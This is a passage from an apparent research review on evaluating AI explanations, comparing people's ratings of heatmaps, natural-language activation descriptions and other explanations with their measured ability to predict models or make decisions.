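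| Heatmap | Where it came from | Average rating, out of 7 | Average error of workers' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The model that made the prediction | 5.37 | 8.0 years |
| Spurious | Another model, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with age | 5.05 | 8.5 years |
| Random | No model; blobs near the edge of the picture | 4.71 | 8.7 years |

The ratings are in the right order, but the random blobs scored only two thirds of a point below the real explanation, and still above the middle of the scale. Workers with no help were wrong by 10.0 years on average, and seeing the prediction alone reduced this to 8.4. Adding a heatmap of any kind did not significantly change accuracy or how closely people followed the model, though the intervals for the latter were too wide to rule out a moderate loss of trust in the random group.

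Workers gave a single rating in answer to two questions: "How easy to understand were the AI's explanations? Did the explanations seem reasonable?" A red blob on a wall is easy to understand, but someone who found it clear and unreasonable had to express both opinions in one number. This may have kept the scores for random heatmaps high. The workers also saw only one heatmap at a time, whereas the 2023 assessors compared two side by side. Some workers did notice the problem. One wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly correct.

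That comment suggests that people can accept a false explanation because they judge it partly by whether the output looks right. In this experiment, the output came from a good model. The 2023 assessors knew that the output was wrong, so they couldn't favour an explanation for that reason, but knowing this doesn't help them identify what caused the output.

### Better-looking heatmaps, similar networks

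Dembinsky and colleagues also studied training methods meant to stop a network from relying on the wrong thing. One family of methods penalises the network during training whenever its heatmap marks anything outside the clothing. Another method trains the network on copies of the images that show only the clothing.

Penalising the heatmap made it look better, raising the share of its total weight that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy on test images whose shortcuts no longer matched the clothing rose by at most 1.6 points on average, so what the networks relied on can't have changed much. Training on the clothing alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but improved the heatmaps less. This training worked best for shortcuts that a mask could remove, such as the square, and less well for a tint over the whole picture.

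A combination of the methods had mixed results. When the square matched the clothing in 95% of the training images, the network did come to rely less on the square. But the heatmap shifted towards the clothing by more than the network's behaviour did, so it became a less accurate guide to what still influenced the output. Some heatmaps had been quite faithful before the treatment, because they highlighted the square.

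No people judged these heatmaps. Overlap with the clothing served as a proxy for what a person would find believable, which is reasonable when the task is to name the item. If a survey had counted people's choices for the networks before and after the penalty, the counts would probably have shown an improvement, but mostly in how the heatmaps looked rather than in the networks.

### Explanations in fluent English

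Heatmaps at least look technical. Recent work produces explanations in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to believe. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method for putting a language model's internal state into words. That state, called an activation, is a long list of numbers that the model computes at each point in a text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the list into a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training reduces the average of

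$$\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, puts the criterion simply: an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

This criterion doesn't rely on human opinion, so it avoids the main weakness of choice counts, but it doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, while the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly the same. For instance, when the model was writing a couplet about a rabbit, the description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. A reader can catch a false quotation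 by looking at the prompt, but Anthropic acknowledges that claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked as easily.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the criterion can't separate true accounts from false ones even in principle. They imagine a state described both as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right numbers, so the second could be false or missing without lowering the score. This seems right about the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly separates the score of a whole description from the truth of each claim in it, and notes that the score is still the main criterion users apply.

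Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on the score alone, though. For the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with the related words, and converted both versions back into numbers. They then added the difference between them to the model's internal state. About half the time, the model ended its line with the new rhyme. This is the same kind of test as deleting "stupid", and it supports the claim that the state influenced the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept such interventions as the proper standard. They worry about claims that a model has a hidden motive or suspects it is being tested, where nobody can observe the truth independently and a reader has little to go on except how convincing the text sounds.

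Later work tries to reduce the false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the training signal so that a description has to narrow down a range of possible activations instead of matching a single one. This limited the growth of false claims in three families of open models. The growth suggests that the flat rate Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw may not hold for other models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests descriptions on practical questions, such as whether a hint misled the model or whether the model made something up without saying so. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them.

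### Does an explanation have to be understandable?

Someone could object that this puts too much weight on faithfulness and too little on understanding, since a full list of the network's multiplications would be faithful but useless. Something close to this happened in some early runs of language autoencoders. The descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving, so the text carried more and more information that no person could read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the start of training to prevent this, because the descriptions were meant for people.

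The objection is correct, so faithfulness can't replace understandability as the single measure of quality. Some philosophers go further and hold that what counts as an explanation depends on the interests of the person asking. Šekrst and Geld reply that their argument holds on that view too. Someone who wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal still needs the answer to be true.

But the objection only supports requiring that people can follow an explanation, which is weaker than requiring that they find it believable. Anyone can follow "The network looked at the coloured square in the corner", but almost nobody would guess it from a picture of a coat. The 2023 question encouraged assessors to judge both at once, so someone who followed a heatmap but found the cause absurd had to leave the box unticked.

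## Do people who say they understand predict the model better?

An assessor who ticks the heatmap for the misread 5 believes it shows a possible reason for the mistake. If the assessor has learned something about the network from the heatmap, they should be better at predicting what the network will do with another 5 whose upper stroke nearly closes. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, separates the understanding people report in questionnaires from the understanding they demonstrate in a task, and notes that the two often don't match.

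### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two tests of this sort. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict how the output would change if the input changed. For the misread 5, the changed input could be the same digit with a few pixels missing from the loop. Anyone who thought the loop caused the error would expect the network to read that version correctly.

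Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned both ideas into detailed procedures. They used two neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
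2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from step 2 again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimate of how much the explanations helped.

The counterfactual test had two rounds. In both, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's output and a changed version of the input. They then predicted the model's output for the changed version. Only the second round included an explanation of the original output.

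The model labelled one original sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. A program replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the label changed to negative. LIME had given all three words tiny weights, so its explanation did not show that replacing them would matter. Across all the techniques, only 7 of 13 answers were right after people had seen an explanation. LIME did better on a sentence that the model labelled positive because of the words "funny" and "moment". Both words remained after the change, so a reader could infer that the label would stay the same.

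### Controls that make the predictions informative

In these tests, an answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird photographs, a participant who named the wrong bird was still marked correct if the model had predicted the same bird.

A test also has to prevent people from reading the answer off the explanation. LIME's explanations in the 2020 study included the model's predicted output, so anyone who saw one for a test item would have known the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained the 16 study examples and tested people on other inputs. They cite three earlier studies that had used the same items for explanation and testing.

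People can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation, so a study needs a baseline. Before seeing explanations, participants in the 2020 study predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for records. Without those figures, a score of 70% after explanations might have looked like a success for either model.

Balancing the items between the model's right and wrong outputs is just as important. The digit network was right 99.8% of the time, so on ordinary test images anyone who can read digits could predict its output almost perfectly without knowing how it works. People tend to predict this way. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, asked 41 people which of two labels an image classifier had given to each of 89 photographs. Without explanations, they expected the classifier to choose the true label in 73% of trials, although it had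 done so for only 30 of the photographs. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs for each class, so always naming the true label would score 50%.

The mix of correct and wrong outputs also affects how helpful the explanations appear. Yang and colleagues showed a second group a heatmap with each photograph. They estimated by regression that heatmaps raised the accuracy of participants' predictions by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when it was right. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs, so the average gain was 8 points. If it had been right on nearly all of them, the same heatmaps would have looked slightly harmful.

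Yang and colleagues also propose a theory of how people interpret a heatmap, which bears on judged understandability. People compare it with the heatmap they would have drawn themselves for each possible label, and lean towards the label with the better match:

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto e^{-\lambda(1 - s_c)}\,P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of people who expect label $c$ for photograph $x$ without a heatmap, and $s_c$ is the similarity between heatmap $e$ and the regions that other people outlined for that label. The constant $\lambda$, fitted to the data, sets how much weight the similarity gets. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's answers across the photographs. Part of that correlation must come from the answers people gave without heatmaps, but adding the similarity term improved the fit. If the theory is right, people judge what a heatmap implies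 by how closely it resembles their own idea of a good explanation. A heatmap that faithfully shows a strange cause could then mislead them.

Practice can also raise scores. In the 2020 study, everyone answered first without explanations and then with them. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that people may learn from the first round, so they gave each condition to different people. They also showed one group heatmaps computed from the image alone, without the model, to test whether seeing any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

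### Clear gains in very few cases

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation techniques in 39 user tests, collecting 2,166 responses from students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. LIME scored words or features, and Anchor gave a rule under which the output would probably stay the same. Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that would flip the output. Prototype classified each input by its resemblance to a stored example and displayed that example. Composite combined the other four.

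The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, and participants' average rating of each technique on a seven-point scale.

| Technique | Change, reviews | Change, records | Rating, reviews | Rating, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
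| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

The 95% intervals extend about 9 to 13 points either side of these changes, and only the gain for LIME on records clearly differs from zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same data by type of test, the only clear gain was 9.5 points, for Prototype in counterfactual simulation. Two of the twenty overlapping comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The study is weak evidence even for the techniques that seemed to work, and it doesn't do much to rule out the others, since their intervals include useful gains.

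### Heatmaps and a model's mistakes

With many more participants, Colin and colleagues found clearer gains, but not for the use that matters most here. People studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without seeing heatmaps. They did this three times. The score for a technique after $K$ study images is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

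where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the images with heatmaps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is that of someone who studied the same images without them. A score of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference.

About 240 people completed each of three tasks. In one, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In another, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, and the classifier had misclassified half of them. The table shows some techniques' scores, combined over the three sessions.

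| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Integrated Gradients, the most popular technique in both 2023 surveys, significantly improved predictions only for leaves. Grad-CAM had the highest score for huskies and wolves and the lowest of the four for foxes. None of the six techniques tested helped with the foxes, the task closest to explaining misbehaviours.

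Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. Highlighted snow is enough to reveal that the husky classifier relies on snow, but a highlighted ear doesn't show which ear shape the classifier associates with a red fox. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. However, there were only three tasks, and they differed in other ways too.

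### Do ratings predict correct answers?

In the 2020 study, participants rated how well each explanation revealed the system's reasons for its output, which is close to what the 2023 assessors judged. Composite had the second-highest average rating for both reviews and records, yet it produced no clear gain in either. But LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain for records, so the averages don't rule out a link between ratings and gains.

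Hase and Bansal looked for a link between ratings and correct predictions in the individual answers from the second counterfactual round. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For records, the interval was −2.6 to 5.3. Both intervals include zero, so the study found no evidence that ratings predict correct answers. But both also include 5 points per step, or about 20 points between a rating of 2 and a rating of 6, which would make ratings quite useful. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not shown there is no association, so it would be a mistake to cite the study as if it had.

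*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which examined language models' explanations of their own answers, gives more reason to doubt the link. For each input, it compared four explanations by how plausible people found them and by how well people could use them to infer the model's answers to related questions. The two measures did not correlate, and the paper argues that noise in the judgements doesn't explain why. The comparison resembles the 2023 surveys, where assessors also chose between explanations of the same output.

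Ratings and tests can also rank techniques differently. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three popular kinds of heatmap using people's opinions and performance, as well as mathematical scores. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, the best technique depended on the measure.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured both confidence and accuracy. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, a language model, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question. They then did the same task while also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from .614 to .634, or about 15 more correct answers in 700.

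The abstract states that explanations "consistently improve" people's accuracy. The results don't support this, because the gain is small enough to be due to chance and there was none for two of the seven types of changed question. The type of question mattered much more than the explanation. People were right 82% of the time when a word such as "all" became "some", but only 36% of the time when the new question reversed an assumption behind the old one. Confidence may also have risen partly because people were seeing the questions for a second time. Still, the explanations sometimes led people astray. One participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading a convincing comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs. (Recent studies often use language models in place of the human predictors, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes.)

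People can still have some sense of which of their answers to trust, even if an explanation makes them too confident overall. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, participants rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale, and the ratings averaged 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for wrong ones.

### Explanations of known correctness

These studies used explanations of unknown faithfulness. Baer and colleagues instead set the correctness of each explanation and measured how this affected both predictions and ratings.

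They generated curves of 200 points, each a random walk with a small peak or valley added. A simulated AI labelled a curve A if the added feature was a peak and B if it was a valley. The random walk had bumps of similar size, so the feature was hard to find by eye. A heatmap showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it could stay visible during the test without giving away the answer. To make a heatmap 70% correct, the team shifted the highlighted region until it covered only 70% of the feature, with the rest of the region on a neighbouring stretch of the curve.

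Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at one level of correctness. They predicted the labels of 20 curves, with feedback after each one, and then the labels of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would score .50. Afterwards they described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
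|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The result for 85% was inconclusive, with an interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher than at 100%. Accuracy fell between 85% and 70%, but not detectably between 70% and 55%, where Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors in an explanation make no difference.

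The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks. At 70% correctness, people were already only 4 points above guessing. The test was almost certain to rule out a further fall of 10 points, because that would have left them well below chance. The averages fit a steady decline to near chance about as well as they fit a threshold. For comparing techniques, the finding that matters is that a heatmap covering 70% of the true cause was nearly useless for prediction in this task.

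Participants also varied widely in accuracy, which the average doesn't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test labels correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the labels at all.

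### Consistent ratings that measure something else

Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. This fell to 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. Across the same conditions, accuracy fell from 19 points above chance to 4 and then 2.5. In the two least correct conditions, about 38 of the 98 people said they understood an AI whose labels none of them could predict more than 15 times out of 20. They said this after 20 rounds of feedback in which they could have noticed their mistakes.

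The five ratings correlated strongly with each other, at .65 to .83, but at most .24 with how accurately people predicted the AI. The ratings are therefore internally consistent but largely lack predictive validity. They appear to reflect a general impression of the explanations, perhaps how satisfying or complete they seemed, more than demonstrated understanding. The study doesn't show what that impression consists of.

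The correlation was weak partly because scores varied by chance. If everyone in a group guessed on all 20 items, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about .11. The actual standard deviations at 70% and 55% correctness were only slightly higher, so most of the variation in those groups' scores was luck, which no rating could have predicted. The stronger evidence against the ratings is that so many people in these groups still said they understood.

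### When ratings did track accuracy

With fully correct heatmaps, the ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy (.28 to .43). At 85% correctness, most of the correlations were already close to zero, even though some people still predicted well and accuracy really did differ between people. When the heatmaps were fully correct, the correlation appeared mainly among the 23 people who predicted at least 16 labels correctly (.21 to .33, compared with −.15 to .10 among the other 28).

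One possible reason is that a correct heatmap lets people find the real pattern and know they have found it, while a displaced heatmap may lead them to a different pattern that seems just as coherent, so they feel they understand it. If so, ratings are more informative when researchers already know the explanation is right than when they need the ratings to find out. The 2023 surveys fall into the less informative case, because nobody knew which of the explanations were faithful. Participants also weren't asked for predictions, so we can't directly check whether the people who ticked an explanation understood the network better.

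This exception needs confirmation. Baer and colleagues planned the comparisons of accuracy in advance, but their analyses of the ratings were exploratory. With about 50 people per condition, the observed correlation could easily fall anywhere between −.28 and .28 even if the true correlation were zero, so the difference between conditions is uncertain. Splitting the participants by accuracy makes the groups even smaller and narrows the range of accuracy scores that the ratings are supposed to track.

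The AI was simulated too and always followed the true rule, so a correct explanation was right about both the AI and the task. But when a model misbehaves, a faithful explanation may show a cause that is wrong for the task. The study also covered only one type of explanation, a heatmap over a curve. It had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether displaced heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help them.

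### What accurate predictions leave out

Prediction is a better test of understanding than opinion, but people can predict well without being able to say why. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted accurately, only 12 named peaks and valleys as the pattern. Nine named something else, such as an overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned to associate a shape under the highlighted region with a label but been unable to put it into words. Others may have had a false theory that happened to give the right answers. A short written answer isn't enough to tell these cases apart. People could also name the right pattern and still predict poorly. When the heatmaps were 85% correct, 9 of the 17 people who named the right pattern got fewer than 16 labels right.

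*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) distinguishes functional understanding, which is enough to operate a system, from structural understanding of how it works inside. Prediction tests measure functional understanding, which may not be enough for a tester who wants to repair a network. *Micro-entries* (2020) recommends adding confidence ratings and written explanations to prediction tasks, because a correct prediction doesn't show that someone knows why the output occurs.

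The choice of prediction task also changes the result. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot and Tintarev, 2025) tested 271 people on a system that recommends restaurants to groups of friends. On average, participants predicted 76% of its recommendations, spotted 86% of its errors and answered 53% of the counterfactual questions correctly. The error questions had two possible answers and the others at least four. After allowing for guessing, people did about equally well at predicting recommendations and spotting errors, but still much worse on the counterfactual questions. Explanations made no significant difference to the overall score or to how well people felt they understood the system. People felt they understood it less well after taking the tests than before.

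Forward simulation may also miss partial understanding. Some students in the 2020 study struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they had to predict. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by giving people one test item after every two training items. It used models that detect fake hotel reviews, which people are bad at, so participants couldn't rely on knowing the true label. For a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, seeing the weights during training hardly changed how well people later predicted the model's output (54.5% correct, compared with 53.1% without them).

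But participants also had to edit each review to reduce the model's confidence in its answer. In the test phase, when the weights were hidden, people who had seen them earlier reduced the model's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for those who had not. They had learned which words mattered, but not how the words combined to produce an output. For BERT, a neural language model, people's edits improved when they saw a list of important words from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT, but not when they saw explanations from LIME or Integrated Gradients.

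## Do the explanations people prefer help them do a task?

Few people need to predict a model's output as part of their job. A tester wants to repair the network that misread the 5, and a doctor wants to make the right diagnosis. Zohdinasab and colleagues didn't give their assessors such a task, so evidence on whether the explanations people prefer are also useful has to come from studies that recorded both opinions and performance.

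### Judging the fat on a plate

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with photographs of meals. A simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Participants saw two kinds of explanation, each for 12 meals. An example-based explanation showed four other meals that the AI had categorised as similar. An ingredient-based explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had identified, sometimes wrongly. On one plate, it had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

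In the first experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, then predicted the AI's decision. In the second, people made the decision themselves. Of the 102 people in that analysis, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw its recommendations with each kind of explanation in turn.

| | Example-based | Ingredient-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
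| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| **Making real decisions** | | |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the two tasks. In the real decisions, most people also trusted the ingredient lists more (65%) and found them more helpful (68%), but participants overruled wrong recommendations more often when they saw the examples (p = .01). Each person saw about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so the 15-point gap means roughly one more error caught for every two people. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

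With this AI, choosing the more popular kind of explanation would have reduced accuracy only slightly. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds, because the AI was usually right, and people did about equally well with either kind when it was. If the AI had been right only half the time, the rates in the table would give 70.5% accuracy with examples and 64.5% with ingredients. The last row of the table matters most for explanations of misbehaviours, because every output being explained is wrong.

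Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from mental effort. People predicting the AI had to study the explanations, found the ingredient lists more demanding and preferred the examples. People making real decisions could skip a demanding explanation and follow the recommendation, and may have thought the AI more competent because its explanation looked like harder work. In a further study, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to attend to the explanations, and 8 preferred the examples. This fits the theory, but the sample is small. The 2023 assessors also only had to study the explanations, so their choices may not match those of a tester who has to repair a network.

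The experiments are also evidence against prediction tests. People predicted the AI about equally accurately with both kinds of explanation, even when the explanations were wrong (40% and 41%), so the test did not reveal the difference that appeared in real decisions. The explanation stayed visible beside the meal in question, so the test measured how well people could read an explanation more than what they had learned from it. Tests that hide the explanation may be better stand-ins for the task people care about, but this study can't show whether they are.

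The paper also reports that explanations of either kind raised accuracy from 68% to 74% (p = .02). This result is less reliable, because the test treats 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation avoids this problem by using the participant as the unit of analysis.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but carries no information about the decision. The idea comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who showed in 1978 that people accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. Two recent experiments compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain information a person can use next time, and with no explanation.

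Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught online workers two chess tactics with up to ten practice puzzles, then tested them on five puzzles without help. The placebic group read messages such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the program's recommendation of the move. For the same puzzle, the actionable group read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once.

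*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), by the same team, asked 189 people in three groups of 63 to choose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should claim their Social Security pensions. A placebic message stated that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. The actionable version added that the person would live long and should therefore file later, for higher monthly payments. After ten practice scenarios, participants made 18 choices in ten test scenarios. They received no explanations during the test and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

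| Test result | No explanations | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pension error, in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The chess score is 1/√(moves × seconds). For a puzzle solved in two moves, a score of 0.129 corresponds to about 30 seconds and 0.102 to about 48.

In both experiments, participants given actionable explanations did significantly better than those given placebic ones (p = .024 for chess and .0025 for pensions). The evidence that they did better than participants given no explanation is weaker, because that difference was significant for pension bonuses but not for pension errors or chess scores. The chess analysis excluded 163 of 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. The exclusions probably don't explain the result, since each group lost about the same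 share (43% to 44%).

Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction with the practice and with the AI agent, and how much its explanations had helped. None of these ratings differed significantly between groups in either experiment. In the pension study, satisfaction with the agent was statistically equivalent for placebic and actionable explanations to within half a point on a seven-point scale. From these ratings alone, researchers could not have told the useful explanations from the empty ones.

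Two things could explain why the ratings didn't reflect the difference. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and someone new to pensions can't tell that a message has left out the rule they need. People can also agree with a statement such as "I enjoyed the AI agent" whether or not they learned anything. Two of the three pension ratings did correlate with performance. People with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (r = −.39 between rating and error) and rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −.32). But participants had just seen their errors and bonuses, and some of the statements they rated were about how well the practice had prepared them for the test, so part of the correlation probably comes from people reporting their own scores.

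Shymanski and colleagues rightly conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on ratings without measuring performance. But the lack of a significant difference in ratings doesn't show that participants noticed no difference between the explanations. In the pension study, participants rated the actionable explanations 0.30 standard deviations more helpful (p = .09). The difference in test error was about 0.60 standard deviations, calculated from the reported averages and test statistic. A larger survey might have detected the difference in ratings, although in the chess study the ratings differed in the opposite direction. Participants might also have recognised the empty explanation immediately if they had seen both side by side, as the 2023 assessors saw competing explanations.

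Recent work still presents ratings as a main result. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text written by a language model to heatmaps and similar displays raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, on five-point scales. The pension experiment shows why gains like these can't establish that people learned anything from the text.

### When the explanation is wrong

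An incorrect explanation can do more harm than an empty one, because it can lead to worse decisions. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people, in four groups of 40, sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's advice was always correct, but some of the explanations, which a language model wrote, were not. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the building but gave a justification that didn't fit the style the AI had named.

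| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While the AI was helping them, people with incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones (p = .021). The gap was 6.5 percentage points, or a little under one building in twelve. People with incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse than people who received advice alone, so the clearest finding is that incorrect explanations do not provide the benefit that correct ones do. Average trust in the AI was almost the same with correct explanations (48.8% of the maximum) as with incorrect ones (47.1%), and slightly lower with advice alone (44.7%).

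Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that incorrect explanations damage people's ability to do the task later, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 72.5% and 63.3% could be due to chance (p = .085). Once the AI was removed, accuracy fell 13.1 points more among people who had seen incorrect explanations than in the group without AI, and 12.9 points more among people who had seen only advice. Nearly all of that fall must come from losing advice that was always correct. People's written descriptions of the styles are better evidence of lasting confusion, since they scored 54.6% after incorrect explanations and 62.4% after advice alone (p = .046).

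Expertise offers some protection against incorrect explanations. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people identify birds, first alone and then with advice and explanations that were sometimes wrong. According to Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Averaging over good and bad explanations can hide such effects. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), highlighting suspected faults made no overall difference to people's performance, because the effect depended on whether the AI and its highlights were accurate.

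### The case for satisfaction

Satisfaction could still matter, because people have to read an explanation before it can help them. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to use an AI and pay attention to its explanations. This is plausible, but *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) supports it only partly. Participants welcomed the explanations, and eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the part of the screen that showed them. Four participants linked explanations to being more willing to act on the advice. Yet explanations didn't significantly change how much advice participants accepted or participants' confidence in their decisions.

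In other studies, opinions and performance improve together. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. An AI recommended settings that were close but not quite right. People succeeded with 54% of the eggs when they had an explanation of which settings to change, and 29% when they didn't. With an explanation, they also agreed more strongly that they understood how the machine worked (3.70 compared with 3.12 on a five-point scale). Explanations in the form of bar charts, rules and sentences produced similar results on both measures.

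Everyone cooked the eggs without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The explanations also nearly gave the answer. For an ostrich egg, one advised an egg temperature between 32 and 34 degrees, and the correct setting was 34. This is useful, but it is more like an instruction than an account of how the AI reached its recommendation.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger example. Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who also read explanations by a language model answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answers. The group with explanations therefore did better than the AI alone, which people with AI advice often fail to do. This group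 also gave the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, so in this study the support people rated highest was also the most useful.

### When opinions and performance agree

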